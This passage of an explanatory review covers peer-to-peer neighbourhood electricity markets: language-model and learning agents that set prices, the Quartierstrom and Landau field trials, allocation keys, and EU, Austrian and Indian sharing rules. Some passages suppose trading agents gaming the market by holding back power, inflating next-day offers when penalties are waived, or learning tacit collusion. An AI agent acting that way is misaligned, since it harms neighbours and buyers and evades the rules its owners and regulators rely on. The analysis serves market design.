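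The lower cost is less impressive than it looks because the simulation gives households with below-median incomes a discount that nobody pays for, so a larger subsidy automatically lowers the total bill. Jadhav and More found that the subsidy level alone explains 98.5% of the variation in the Gini coefficient across their eight policies. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether a language model picks a good subsidy level. A fixed rule with a more generous subsidy might do just as well, and a subsidy funded by other households would lower the cost less or not at all.

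That would also explain why the size of the model hardly mattered. A model with 235 billion parameters had a Gini coefficient of 0.302, and one with 0.8 billion had 0.306 while using about a twenty-fourth of the energy per decision. A 27-billion-parameter model that reasons at length did worse, at 0.336. In 18 of 20 decisions, it used up its text allowance before answering, so the market fell back on default limits. A community could run the smallest model locally on a laptop, although it should first compare the model with a simple formula.

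The grid check left no violations of voltage or line limits, compared with 55 without it. Jadhav and More present this as a comparison with direct control by the language model, but the model sets only prices and subsidies in both cases. The 55 violations came from selfish traders whose trades were not checked against the grid's limits. The check eliminates violations by design, since the program shrinks the trades until they meet those limits.

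Reducing everyone's trades by the same factor is simple and treats households alike, but it wastes capacity, as equal export limits did on the line with three homes.

### What price limits can achieve

A price ceiling and floor help because they work regardless of which software a household uses. When supply equals demand, any price between them can be an equilibrium, so moving them closer together narrows the range of ways buyers and sellers can split the gains from trade.

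Price limits also make holding back power less attractive. In the three-household example, under the clearing rule that lets the price jump, the seller gains nothing by offering all 6 kWh and 40 ct by offering only 4. With a floor of 12 ct and a ceiling of 14 ct, it gains 10 ct by offering everything and 16 ct by holding back. The extra gain from holding back falls from 40 to 6 ct, but the community still loses 10 ct when the seller does it. A single fixed price would remove this extra gain, but it has the same drawback for batteries as the mid-market rate.

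The designer still has to choose the price level. *From Individual Consumers to Energy Communities* (2026) simulated a Swiss community with local prices from 0.06 to 0.12 francs per kWh. Higher prices favoured households with solar panels and lower ones favoured those without, and the percentage savings were most even at about 0.10 francs. A community with a different mix of panels and consumers would need a different price. Behrunani and colleagues can calculate such prices without changing the trades, but they note that this does not work if households value power differently depending on who sells it.

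Fairness targets can also have unintended effects. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (2026) examined an aggregator that buys flexibility from three groups of consumers and evens out how much energy each group provides. This benefited high-income consumers and burdened low-income ones, the opposite of what most policymakers want. FairMarket-RL's score for equal sales has a similar limitation, because it compares only households that have something to sell.

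The designer can also divide the gain after the trades. In *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (2026), ten prosumers use more or less power than planned, and the community settles the differences together. Over a simulated day, the Shapley value gave the lowest Gini coefficient in every period with a gain to share. Neither the nucleolus nor a proportional rule was consistently better than the other. *An Explainable Equity-Aware P2P Energy Trading Framework for Socio-Economically Diverse Microgrid* (Theja and Pal, 2025) combines cooperative game theory with optimisation and a learned adjustment for equity.

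### Owners who replace their agents

An agent trained with FairMarket-RL's bonuses gives up some of its owner's money for points that exist only in training. In the three-household example, an agent that settles for an equal split sells at 13.3 ct and gains its owner 16.7 ct in an afternoon, while one that sells at 18 ct gains 40 ct. Over 150 such afternoons a year, the difference is €35. Many owners might not bother to switch agents for that amount, but a software company could advertise the extra income.

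*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) calls it "unrealistic to expect a profit-maximizing firm to voluntarily consider fairness notions". It instead uses reinforcement learning to train a planner to set taxes that make fair prices more profitable. Households may be more generous than firms, especially towards neighbours they know, but a market that depends on their generosity to be fair is fragile.

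Replacing a single agent can raise the price for everyone, even if all the other agents still ask low prices. Suppose twenty sellers and twenty buyers trade 1 kWh each in a k-double auction with k = 0.5. Buyers bid the retail price of 20 ct, like FairMarket-RL's consumers, and all sellers' agents have learned to ask 13 ct, so the price is 16.5 ct. If one owner installs an agent that asks 19 ct, that ask becomes the marginal one and the price rises to 19.5 ct. The buyers' total gain falls from 70 to 10 ct. With one more seller asking 13 ct, the agent asking 19 ct would sell nothing, so the danger is greatest when supply is tight.

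The designer could pay the fairness bonus in real money, for instance from a small levy on local trades. An owner who switched to a greedier agent would then lose the bonus. The payments would need an exact formula, since households are unlikely to accept deductions based on a language model's impression. The formula would also have to avoid rewarding a seller for a larger share of sales.

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, studied households that choose when to run their appliances, at a price that rises with total demand. In their example, two households want to start an appliance at the same hour. If both do, each pays $500. If one waits, it pays $250 for electricity and bears $300 of inconvenience, while the other pays $250. The total falls from $1,000 to $800, but neither wants to be the one who waits. If they take turns waiting,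 each bears an average of $400 a day, which is $100 less than if neither waited.

Perera and colleagues proved that taking turns can be an equilibrium between agents that remember the last round, provided they give enough weight to future rewards. Agents that gave future rewards little weight usually failed to reach this equilibrium. The researchers then gave agents an extra reward in training for giving up their best immediate choice when doing so left both them and the others better off than usual. An agent can tell whether this condition is met from total demand and prices, without information about its neighbours' appliances. With the extra reward, even agents that gave future rewards little weight learned to take turns, which cut costs by about 25% in one version of the game.

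The simulations also paired cooperative agents, which had the extra reward, with ordinary ones. Both did better than two ordinary agents would have, so an owner who adopts a cooperative agent early doesn't lose by doing so. But when agents cared little about the future, the ordinary agents gained more, because the cooperative ones were more likely to wait first. The cooperative agent's owner may then compare bills with a neighbour, conclude that the neighbour's software is better, and switch.

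The analysis of mixed groups uses a simplified two-player game in which every player is a consumer, so nobody profits from a high price. In a market with sellers, the same patience and memory could help agents keep prices up. Neither FairMarket-RL nor EqGrid includes a test in which some households run different software. Their developers could add one by replacing the trained agents one at a time with agents that pursue only profit, and recording how much each replaced agent's owner gains and how much the neighbours' bills change.

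## Field trials with households and automated bidders

In simulations, every household bids in every period and its equipment follows the plan. In a real market, organisers have to persuade neighbours to join, who may then lose interest. Two long trials with real bills, one in Switzerland and one in Germany, give evidence on how people trade. In the German trial, a learning agent also bid for one of the households.

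### Quartierstrom: 37 participants and their own price limits

The Quartierstrom ("neighbourhood electricity") field trial ran in the Swiss town of Walenstadt from January 2019 to January 2020. The participants were 35 households, a flower shop and a nursing home. About 30 of them had solar panels, and slides by Tiefenbeck (2019), who led the research at ETH Zurich, list nine storage systems.

*Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading in the Real World* (Wörner, Ableitner and colleagues, 2019) describes the market's first three months. Participants used a slider in a web portal to set the highest price they would pay for a neighbour's solar power, and panel owners also set the lowest price they would accept. Every 15 minutes, software on the electricity meters turned these limits into orders for a double auction. Each matched pair traded at the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits, so neighbours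 could pay different prices in the same 15-minute period. Wörner and colleagues chose this rule over a single common price because they expected it to make collusion harder and prices steadier.

The local utility company charged 20.75 centimes per kWh and paid 9.79 for exports. Neighbours traded at an average price of 16.8 centimes, so sellers earned about 7 centimes more per kWh than the utility paid, and buyers saved about 4. All participants were better off than under the utility's tariffs. Those without panels saved 6.7% on their bills, and panel owners earned on average 32% more for the electricity they sold.

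The neighbourhood's solar panels covered 26.3% of its consumption in those winter months, compared with 15.5% if each household had used only its own panels. Most of the increase comes from how the electricity was counted, since the surplus would have flowed to the nearest homes anyway. Over the full year the share was 33%, according to a statement by Quartierstrom (2020). That is close to the 30% that Bose and colleagues simulated for trading in which households did not shift their demand, although a much larger proportion of the Swiss participants had panels.

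Neighbours could have traded 16,439 kWh in the first three months but traded only 14,092 kWh, because some buyers' price limits were below the sellers'. The missing 14% would have been worth about 260 francs to the community. Theory predicts this kind of lost trade when both sides hold out for a better price, and Wörner and colleagues report that it was becoming less common.

### Surveys and bids

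Before the trial, 17 of 31 participants who answered a survey said they would pay extra for local power, and 13 said they would for solar power. Few offered to pay extra once their answers affected their bills. In the first three months, only 11% of buying orders were above the utility's price, all from six participants. No seller offered power below the feed-in tariff as a favour to the neighbours. Over the whole year, buyers' price limits averaged just under 19 centimes, and fewer than a tenth were above the utility's price.

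One possible reason is that participants knew local power carried lower grid fees, so sellers could earn more even at a lower price. Another is the portal's design. In *Empirical case study of a digitally enabled energy community with prosumers*, Staudt and Richter (2025) report the same decline in the German trial and point out that both portals displayed the supplier's price next to the slider. People tend to use such a number as a reference point. One German participant said, "You would certainly try not to pay more."

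Researchers disagree about whether falling bids show that people understood the market. *Bidding on a Peer-to-Peer Energy Market* analyses a full year of Quartierstrom's bids and concludes that participants understood the mechanism surprisingly well and learned over time. Staudt and Richter consider falling bids a sign of misunderstanding, because bidding lower is not always the best strategy under Quartierstrom's rule.

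Suppose two buyers with limits of 19 and 17 centimes want 1 kWh each, and two sellers ask 11 and 13. If the market matches the highest limit with the lowest ask and sets the price halfway between them, both pairs trade at 15 centimes. If the first buyer lowers their limit to 16, they are matched with the seller who asks 13 and pay 14.5 centimes, while the other buyer pays 14 without changing their limit. A lower limit can therefore save money, but here a cut of 3 centimes saves only 0.5, and it raises the risk of missing a trade when sellers ask more.

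### Who wants to set prices?

About 30% of Quartierstrom's participants wanted to set prices themselves, 35% preferred automatic prices, and the remaining 35% did not use the portal or did not answer the surveys.

For one month, the researchers switched off the price limits and let a formula set the price according to how scarce local solar power was. No trades were then lost over price, so all the power that neighbours could use when it was produced stayed in the neighbourhood. Quartierstrom reports that a little over half of households preferred this system. This matches the three groups if it counts only households that stated a preference (35 out of 65, or 54%).

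Surprisingly, participants who often used the portal tended to prefer automatic pricing, while those who rarely used it tended to prefer setting prices themselves. The frequent users may have noticed how little they gained by changing their price limits. Tiefenbeck concluded that individual pricing would not be decisive for future local markets.

The project continued as Quartierstrom 2.0, with automatic pricing. m-q.ch's *Electricity trading among neighbours* reports that the new version dropped the blockchain, the shared digital ledger that had recorded the trades. The developers also considered letting participants choose whose power to buy, such as an aunt's or a local farmer's, instead of setting a price. Participants most valued the original portal for letting them see production, consumption and trades as they happened.

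### Landau: falling bids and little response to prices

The Landau Microgrid Project took place in a neighbourhood with 118 homes and a private grid owned by the local utility company. Eleven households joined. Each received a tablet worth about €100 and a digital meter, and could save between €25 and €120 over the project. Charges were 13.31 ct/kWh lower for electricity that stayed within the neighbourhood than for power from outside.

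The utility owned 23 kW of solar panels and a gas-fired unit that produced heat and power. Three of the households installed their own panels during the project. None had a battery, an electric car or a heat pump.

Participants bid separately for solar and gas-fired power, and an auction cleared each source every 15 minutes. The program cleared the more popular source first, and this was always solar. All buyers of a source paid the same price. For most of the trial, that price was the highest accepted ask, so the utility largely determined it. In the last phases, the price was the lowest accepted bid, as in a k-double auction with k = 1.

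All eleven households had said beforehand that they would pay extra for local renewable power. The eight that remained pure consumers initially bid an average of 25.1 ct/kWh for solar power, above the supplier's price of 23.7 ct. By September 2020 their average bid had fallen to 20.1 ct, and only two still bid above the supplier's price.

They also rarely changed their bids. Over 13 months, these eight households did so 12, 8, 7, 4, 4, 3, 0 and 0 times, and about three-quarters of the changes came within a day of a report from the researchers. A simulated agent that bids every 15 minutes can change its price more often in one day than all eight households combined did in the whole trial. Participants complained that the market was hard to understand and that changing a bid often made no difference to what they paid. They liked the regular reports on their consumption and costs, and several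 asked to keep receiving them after the trial.

To test whether prices would change when people use electricity, the researchers cut the price of the utility's solar power from 20 to 10 ct/kWh between 10 am and 2 pm. Six households used a larger share of their electricity in those hours than before, three used a smaller share, and two gave mixed results. When whole days were cheaper, ten of the eleven used less electricity than usual. The three households with panels believed they had shifted their electricity use to sunny hours, but their meters showed no shift.

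Homes without large flexible devices had little incentive to shift demand. A household that runs a 1 kWh washing cycle three times a week would save about €16 a year by always moving it from an hour priced at 20 ct/kWh to one priced at 10 ct/kWh. At least for households that must shift demand by hand, the results therefore do not support simulations such as that of Mengelkamp and colleagues, in which shifted demand cut the peak by up to 40%.

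### A learning agent in a real market

One participant suggested having an agent bid instead. Bent Richter, who helped run the project, built one and let it bid for a consenting household from 1 February to 4 April 2021. *Digitizing Citizen Energy Communities* (Richter, 2022) describes the agent's design and results.

The household had never changed its bid and was more interested in its consumption data than in trading. Every 15 minutes, a script acting as its agent logged into its account and entered a new bid for solar power. The agent set only the price and did not control when the household used electricity.

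The agent used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. Its actions were the whole-cent bids from 0 to 32 ct. Its inputs covered the previous hour: the market price, the gap between that price and its own bid, and the neighbourhood's total supply and demand. Richter rounded the supplier's price to 24 ct and gave the agent these rewards:

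- **Bid above the market price:** −(bid − market price)²
- **Bid below the market price, so the household bought from the supplier:** −(bid − 24)²
- **Bid equal to the market price:** a bonus of about 0.5, or about 1 if the bid was also lower than the agent's recent price-setting bids

These rewards differ from the household's bill. When a bid fails, the household pays the supplier 24 ct whether it bid 11 or 23 ct, but the agent's penalty is 169 for the lower bid and 1 for the higher. When a bid succeeds, the household pays the market price however high it bid, but the agent loses points for bidding above that price. Richter wanted the agent to find the price-setting bid and push it down.

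The agent first trained in a simulation. For the simulation, Richter varied the project's recorded data within a range of 20% to produce 1.5 million trading periods, equivalent to about 43 years.

### The agent's savings

The live test covered 5,980 periods. In 4,021 of them the panels produced nothing, so the solar bid made no difference. In the remaining periods, supply exceeded demand 1,113 times and fell short 846 times.

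When solar power was plentiful, the agent bid only 11, 12 or 13 ct, close to the feed-in tariff of 11 ct. When solar power was scarce, about half of its bids were between 21 and 24 ct, but many were much lower. Its most common low bids were 13 and 16 ct, which Richter attributes to two neighbours whose bids stayed at 12 and 17 ct. A bid of 13 ct, for example, could win just ahead of the neighbour at 12 ct and set a low price for everyone.

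To estimate the agent's effect, Richter recalculated the same two months with a fixed bid instead of the agent. In periods with solar power, the household's average electricity cost was 16.4 ct/kWh with the fixed bid and 16.2 ct/kWh with the agent. Richter estimates the saving at €2.12 over the two months. Even that may be too high, because a saving of 0.2 ct/kWh would add up to €2.12 only if the household used about 1,000 kWh in 490 hours, several times what a typical home uses.

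The average cost in periods with solar power was 18.6 ct in November and December, before the agent started. Comparing the live test with those months overstates the agent's performance, because solar output was 53% higher and demand 16% lower during the test. The recalculation is fairer, though it assumes that the neighbours would have made the same bids without the agent. This is plausible because they rarely changed their bids.

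### Why a low fixed bid was already nearly optimal

Richter's game model explains why so little was left to save. In its equilibrium, which is the usual one for a double auction, the price is the feed-in tariff of 11 ct when supply covers demand and the supplier's price of 24 ct when it does not.

Suppose the panels produce 8 kWh and the eleven households want 5 kWh. Every bid of at least 11 ct succeeds, and the lowest successful bid sets the price for everyone. If one household always bids 12 ct, all eleven pay 12 ct, and a perfect agent could lower the price by only one more cent.

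When solar power is scarce, a fixed bid of 12 ct/kWh usually fails, and the household pays the supplier 24 ct/kWh. The average market price in those periods was 20.4 ct/kWh, so the household missed a saving of only 3.6 ct/kWh. When solar power was plentiful, the household saved 12 ct/kWh.

The two accounts of the trial differ on who made the low bid. Staudt and Richter write that the household in the test would have continued to bid 12 ct. Richter's thesis gives the household's earlier bid as 22 ct and attributes the 12 ct bid to a neighbour. In both versions, a fixed bid of 12 ct kept the price low in sunny periods, so the agent could improve little. The accounts also differ on whether the household itself would have missed out in periods of scarcity.

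### When every household has an agent

Richter then replaced all participants with agents and simulated the same two months again. The agents trained at the same time, each adapting to the others' bids. The last row of the table follows from the game model and the number of periods of each kind.

| Market | Source of the figures | Price when solar power was plentiful | Price when it was scarce | Average price with solar power | The household's cost |
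|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Recalculated from real bids | 12.0 ct | 20.4 ct | 15.6 ct | 16.4 ct |
| One agent among people | Live trading | 11.5 ct | 19.9 ct | 15.1 ct | 16.2 ct |
| Agents for everyone | Simulated | 13.4 ct | 21.7 ct | 17.0 ct | 18.0 ct |
| Equilibrium with perfect information | Calculated | 11 ct | 24 ct | 16.6 ct | not calculated |

When all its neighbours also used agents, the household paid more than it would have if nobody had used one, because the neighbours' fixed low bids no longer kept prices down. When solar power was scarce, the agents outbid one another, as theory predicts. When it was plentiful, they sometimes misjudged it as scarce and all bid too high. Richter suggests that some of them needed longer training.

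Richter concludes that an agent's advantage shrinks as more households use one. The evidence covers only the cases where one household or every household has an agent, so it does not show how fast the advantage disappears or whether the first few users keep it. It also does not show whether agents that kept learning would adjust as neighbouring households adopted agents.

The rise in prices favoured sellers, as it did among the language-model traders, but its cause is clearer. The human buyers had bid low, so sellers had received less than the equilibrium price in periods of scarcity. Richter sees the change partly as a correction, because higher income for sellers encourages investment in solar panels. He proposes replacing the auction with a tariff of 11 ct when local supply covers demand and 24 ct when it does not. That would be much simpler than eleven competing agents, but one side would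 still receive the whole gain from trade in every period.

### Who benefits when only some households have agents?

In Landau, the single agent also helped neighbours who didn't have one. It lowered the average market price by 0.5 ct in periods with solar power, and every successful buyer paid that lower price. Its owner's average cost fell by only 0.2 ct, partly because its low bids sometimes failed and the household had to buy from the supplier. The two averages are not exactly comparable, since the first weights every period equally and the second depends on how much the household used, but most of the benefit probably went to other buyers. The utility and the three households with panels earned less.

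Neighbours can also lose out to an agent when there isn't enough solar power for everyone. An agent that bids 24 ct gets its share before a neighbour whose bid has stayed at 20 ct for a year. Richter does not report the neighbours' individual costs, so the overall effect on each of them is unknown.

Prices can also fall abruptly when several agents bid low. Suppose eleven households want 1 kWh each and only 8 kWh is available. If eight bid 24 ct and three bid 11 ct, the price is 24 ct. If one more household lowers its bid to 11 ct, one of the four low bidders gets the last kWh and the price for all eight buyers falls to 11 ct. The other three low bidders pay the supplier 24 ct, as before. Richter notes that buyers could collude in this way. Agents run by one company could take turns missing out on the local energy, at the sellers' expense.

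These findings come from one household's agent in a group of eleven, during two months of late winter and early spring. The households had volunteered, and those in both trials lived in fairly well-off, German-speaking neighbourhoods. Simulations by Wagner and colleagues suggest that an agent for a home with a battery would have had more to decide and more to gain.

### Agents that control appliances

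Older American trials tested control over when a home uses electricity, a capability the Landau agent lacked. Households in these trials bid for power on a local grid but did not sell solar power to one another.

In the Olympic Peninsula project in Washington State, 112 homes received digital thermostats and controllers that responded to the price, according to *Gridwise Olympic Peninsula Project Final Report* by Kiesling, who took part in the research. *Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control* (Chassin and Kiesling, 2008) describes the market as a double auction that cleared every five minutes and included households directly. The official report, *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects; Part I. Olympic Peninsula Project*, concludes that price is an effective signal for managing grid congestion. The project's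 researchers said that peak loads fell by 15% on average, according to Electricity Forum's *PNNL project gives consumers a say in saving energy*.

In 2013, the utility AEP Ohio ran a similar auction for about 200 homes on four feeders. Widergren (2019) explains that each home's air conditioning bid automatically every five minutes, while the owner chose only a balance between comfort and economy. Owners could therefore influence the bids without understanding the auction, whereas many participants in Landau found theirs hard to understand.

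AEP Ohio also ran a separate market on each feeder. The price combined the regional wholesale price with the feeder's capacity limits, so households had a reason to respond to both. A shortage of capacity on one feeder could raise the price for the homes on it. Prices in Landau and Quartierstrom did not reflect these limits.

The newer German project BEST connected local markets with forecasts, home energy management and grid charges that varied by time and place. Reiner Lemoine Institut's *Project Report "BEST"* states that field tests confirmed the approach's potential and that wider use would require better metering and common technical standards.

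The Ohio trial also protected households from the risks of automated bidding. *Customer Engagement in AEP gridSMART Residential Transactive System* (2014) reports that the utility billed participants at real-time prices but guaranteed that nobody would pay more over the year than on the ordinary flat tariff. Under such a guarantee, somebody else has to cover the loss when an agent bids badly or prices stay high, so the market may need outside money.

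## Energy sharing schemes and their rules in 2026

The Swiss, German and American trials all ran auctions, but most neighbours who share electricity outside trials seem to do so without one. A formula called an allocation key divides the local electricity among the members, who pay a price that the scheme or a contract sets in advance. A trading agent can't bid in these schemes, so it can't undercut a neighbour or hold out for a better price.

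### Austria's thousands of schemes

Austria had 3,868 renewable energy communities in June 2025, according to *Energiegemeinschaften in Österreich* (2025), a presentation by Vienna's Chamber of Labour (AK Wien) that uses figures from the energy regulator E-Control. *Forschungsbericht 2026* (2026), from the electricity industry association Oesterreichs Energie, gives more than 5,590 at the end of 2025. It also lists 1,000 citizen energy communities, whose members need not live near the plant, and 5,000 shared generation plants, which typically serve one apartment building. These figures don't show how many participants the schemes have, how much members save or how evenly they share the savings.

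In these schemes, smart meters record each member's consumption and production every 15 minutes. A fixed method then splits each reading into electricity from inside and outside the community (Eichberger, 2025). The grid operator vorarlberg netz asks each community to name its allocation key in its contract with the operator (*Energiegemeinschaften Kundenanleitung*, 2025). The industry manual, *Handlungsanweisung EAG* (Oesterreichs Energie, 2022), describes two allocation models, one static and one dynamic.

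The price is a separate decision. EEG Klimafittes Kühnring, a non-profit association in Lower Austria that runs entirely on its members' solar panels, publishes its consumption and feed-in prices in a quarterly sheet, the *Tarifblatt* (2026).

In Austria, energy sharing schemes usually allocate energy by formula. The same is probably true in most of Europe, but EU law also allows automated trading platforms, and only a count of schemes by method would confirm it.

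### Static and dynamic keys

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1007* (2026) defines a sharing key as the formula that determines how shared production counts towards each participant's bill. A static key gives each home a fixed percentage, while a dynamic key changes with what the homes use in each period. CWaPE, the energy regulator of Belgium's Wallonia region, lists equal fixed shares, specific fixed shares and shares in proportion to consumption. A scheme can also share production over several rounds, so that homes with unmet demand receive what others could not use.

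Suppose a shared solar roof produces 10 kWh in one period, while homes A, B and C use 2, 4 and 9 kWh. In the second row of the table, the homes paid 50%, 30% and 20% of the cost of the panels.

| Key | A receives | B receives | C receives | Left for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds, one round | 2 kWh | 3.3 kWh | 3.3 kWh | 1.3 kWh |
| Shares of 50, 30 and 20%, one round | 2 kWh | 3 kWh | 2 kWh | 3 kWh |
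| In proportion to consumption | 1.3 kWh | 2.7 kWh | 6 kWh | 0 kWh |
| Equal thirds, two rounds | 2 kWh | 4 kWh | 4 kWh | 0 kWh |

The dynamic key favours C, the heaviest user, which gets 60% of the solar power. It also covers two-thirds of each home's consumption, so C could argue that it is perfectly fair. Equal thirds favour A and B. With a retail price of 20 ct/kWh and a feed-in tariff of 10 ct/kWh, the community loses 10 ct on each kWh left over. That comes to 13 ct per round with equal thirds and 30 ct with shares by investment.

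The Commission recommends a gradual move from static to dynamic keys because of their value to the energy system and the participants. In this example, a static key with a second round gets the same result and divides the power more evenly.

### What an agent can still gain under a key

At a fixed price of 15 ct inside the scheme, a seller has no reason to hold power back, as it does under the mid-market rate. A buyer's agent can't change the price, but under a dynamic key it can change its owner's share of the energy.

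Suppose C's agent moves 5 kWh of car charging from the night into the sunny period. C now uses 14 of the homes' 20 kWh, so its share rises from 6 to 7 kWh, and the shares of A and B fall to 1 and 2 kWh. C's owner saves 5 ct, and the neighbours lose 5 ct between them. The community gains nothing, because it was already using all its solar power. If the roof had produced 20 kWh, the same charging would have used power that otherwise went to the supplier. Under equal thirds with two rounds, C would gain nothing by charging when solar power is scarce.

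The amounts are small, and C has to use electricity to get them, whereas changing a bid uses none. Agents in Austria will soon have another decision to make, however. A home that belongs to several schemes divides its electricity among them with a participation factor, which members will be able to adjust several times a day from April 2028, according to WKO, the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber. If one scheme pays 12 ct and another 16 ct, a seller's agent could keep moving the seller's power to whichever pays more. Schemes might then have to compete on price for the same rooftop solar power.

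### Austria's peer-to-peer contracts

Since October 2026, Austrians have also been able to share electricity without founding an association or company. Two or more people or firms sign a peer-to-peer contract. Klima- und Energiefonds' *Peer-to-Peer-Verträge (P2P)* (2025), the official guidance, explains how it works:

- The parties agree on a price in cents per kWh, which can be zero.
- Every 15 minutes, the grid operator's system allocates the power according to actual production and consumption.
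- Sellers don't guarantee a minimum amount, and buyers don't have to take one. The owner of the panels sells the rest elsewhere.
- Each participant needs a smart meter and keeps an ordinary supply contract.
- Households and small businesses can generally leave with two weeks' notice.

Unlike energy communities, the parties to these contracts may seek a profit, so a seller can bargain for a price near the top of the band. The buyer can refuse or leave and still has a supplier. Software could handle the bargaining, much like the negotiating agents that Etukudor and colleagues simulated, but it would do so when the parties sign or change a contract rather than in each of the year's 35,040 quarter-hours.

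In APA-OTS's *Peer-to-Peer-Verträge* (2026), published on 2 October, the ministry said that people could share electricity across several grid operators' areas and that reduced grid fees were possible. But according to Klima- und Energiefonds, all participants must for now have the same grid operator, and sharing across operators will probably start in April 2027. Reduced fees for peer-to-peer contracts are not expected before January 2027. Until then, only members of local and regional renewable energy communities are entitled to them.

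### The European right to energy sharing

Austria's contracts put into practice a right created by the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1711* (2024). The legal article *Unpacking the Electricity Market Design Reform* explains that the reform turned energy sharing from an activity of energy communities into a general right. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to give this right to all households, small and medium-sized firms and public bodies.

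Participants may share renewable power by private agreement or through a legal entity. The supplier must deduct the shared power from the participants' metered consumption, though taxes, levies and network charges can still apply. The directive's preamble allows static, variable and dynamic calculation methods, and payments automated by a peer-to-peer platform. A local market with trading agents is therefore legal, but member states don't have to build one.

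Participants may also appoint an organiser to handle contracts and bills and to help manage batteries and flexible appliances. One organiser could run the agents of a whole neighbourhood. Organisers must treat customers without discrimination and keep their prices and terms transparent.

Adoption is uneven. In April 2026, the European Commission reported "incomplete or delayed transposition" of the older EU rules on energy communities. *Sharing money instead of kilowatts?* (Kullamäe, 2026) describes how Latvia amended its law in January 2023 but adopted the technical rules only at the end of 2024. Latvian neighbours still have no working way to share electricity, so communities split bills and costs by hand. In Germany, idw's *Energy Sharing besser umsetzen* (2026) reported in October that energy sharing was possible only with extra coordination among participants.

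### India's pilot with bids and offers

India is testing trading instead of an allocation key. In February 2026, the regulators of Delhi and Uttar Pradesh approved a six-month pilot in which owners of rooftop panels sell power to consumers across the state border. According to Power Peak Digest's *India's interstate P2P electricity trading pilot tests regulatory readiness* (2026), participants post bids and offers on a digital marketplace and agree on contracts for the next day. PVVNL, the distribution company on the Uttar Pradesh side, tells participants on its web page *P2P Energy Trading* to use an approved app, and the trades are settled in their electricity bills.

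The launch drew more attention than the trading has so far. At a summit in February, a farmer sold 6 units (kWh) of solar power to a shop owner in Delhi for 30 rupees, as pv magazine India's *REC conducts live demo of peer‑to‑peer decentralized energy transaction* (2026) reported. Dey (2026), in *UPERC Extends Interstate P2P Renewable Energy Trading Pilot to March 2027*, gives the distribution company's figures for settled trades:

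| Month in 2026 | Settled trades |
|---|---|
| February | 2 |
| March | 4 |
| April | 266 |
| May | 567 |
| June | 288 |
| July | 37 |

There were 1,164 trades in six months, but this total doesn't show how many people took part, because one household can trade many times. Trade fell by 93% between May and July. The monsoon may explain some of the fall, since it reduces solar output, but low gains may also have discouraged people from trading. The regulator in Uttar Pradesh has extended the pilot to the end of March 2027.

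The charges help explain why the gains could be low. Renewable Watch's *Evolving Market Design* (2026) lists a transaction charge of 0.42 rupees per kWh, which buyer and seller share equally, and 1.01 rupees for grid use in Uttar Pradesh. On a sale at the farmer's price of 5 rupees, the charges would total 1.43 rupees. If the buyer pays for the grid, the seller keeps 4.79 rupees and the buyer pays 6.22. Power Peak Digest expects many panel owners to gain little compared with India's existing net-metering rules, which credit their exports against their consumption.

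Strategic agents could also exploit the pilot's rules. To encourage people to join, the regulators suspended the usual penalties for sellers who deliver less than they sold and buyers who take less than they bought. A seller's agent could offer 10 kWh for tomorrow while expecting only 6, in case there is more sun than forecast. Meter readings prevent it from being paid for power it didn't deliver, but the inflated offer could displace an honest one. If the waiver became permanent, agents that maximise revenue could quickly learn to do this.

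### Who can join, who owns the panels and who pays for the grid

With an allocation key, households don't compete through bids, but three older sources of unfairness remain. One is that a household needs a smart meter to join. Austria and India both require one, and Power Peak Digest calls India's rollout uneven.

The price inside a scheme divides the gain between members who produce and those who only consume, so it matters who owns the panels. If each member has one vote and consumers outnumber producers, the consumers could push the price down, while a founder who owns most of the panels could keep it high. The EU directive obliges member states to help vulnerable and energy-poor customers join sharing schemes, for instance with subsidies or a reserved share of the production. Public authorities that run sharing projects must open them to these customers, and member states should try to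 ensure that they receive at least 10% of the shared energy on average. The benefit per home is modest. A household that receives 500 kWh a year at 5 ct/kWh below the retail price saves €25.

Grid-fee discounts for energy sharing can also raise bills for homes outside the scheme. Suppose a town has 1,000 homes, and 100 of them each share 1,000 kWh a year with a discount of 3 ct/kWh on the grid fee. The grid operator loses €3,000 a year. If its costs stay the same and it spreads the loss equally over all the homes, each pays €3 more, and members still save €27. If 500 homes join, every home pays €15 more, and members save only €15.

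The discount is justified if sharing lowers the cost of the grid, but sharing doesn't do this automatically. In the simulation by Mengelkamp and colleagues, trading alone left the annual peak unchanged. The European Commission advises regulators to assess how much flexibility local sharing offers at each place in the grid and use the result when setting charges. It also wants member states to check that schemes don't disadvantage people who choose not to join.

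The problem is larger in India, where industrial and commercial customers pay more so that farmers and low-income households can pay less. Buyers who move to peer-to-peer trading could avoid paying this subsidy. Uttar Pradesh has waived the surcharge that normally recovers it. Power Peak Digest considers the waiver manageable in a small pilot but sensitive at a larger scale.

### Who answers for an agent

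Responsibility is clearest when an agent gets quantities wrong. Under the EU directive, participants pay for the imbalances they cause unless they delegate this duty to another company, such as an aggregator. If a household's agent promises power and fails to deliver it, the household or its aggregator pays.

Rules on how agents set prices are weaker. The 2024 revision of REMIT, the EU's regulation against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to maintain risk controls and notify their regulator. Austria has tightened its enforcement rules to match, according to notes on the new law from the Bundeskanzleramt (the federal chancellery). But REMIT counts a contract to supply a final customer as a wholesale product only if that customer can use more than 600 GWh a year, about as much as 170,000 homes.

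A sale between neighbours therefore almost certainly falls outside REMIT, but REMIT does cover an aggregator that sells pooled battery power on a wholesale exchange. The same program could be subject to REMIT in one market and not in the other.

EU competition law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses, but it allows each business to adapt to its competitors' prices on its own. If agents learned to punish undercutting without any contact between their owners, they could meet every test for tacit collusion without breaking any rule. It is also unclear whether a household that sells its surplus counts as a business.

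A company that supplies software to competing sellers would be in a weaker position. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors state that a firm can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, a Lithuanian booking platform had capped the discounts travel agencies could offer. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message announcing the cap and did not distance themselves from it could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. A software supplier that deliberately kept prices high through the agents of competing sellers could face a similar case.

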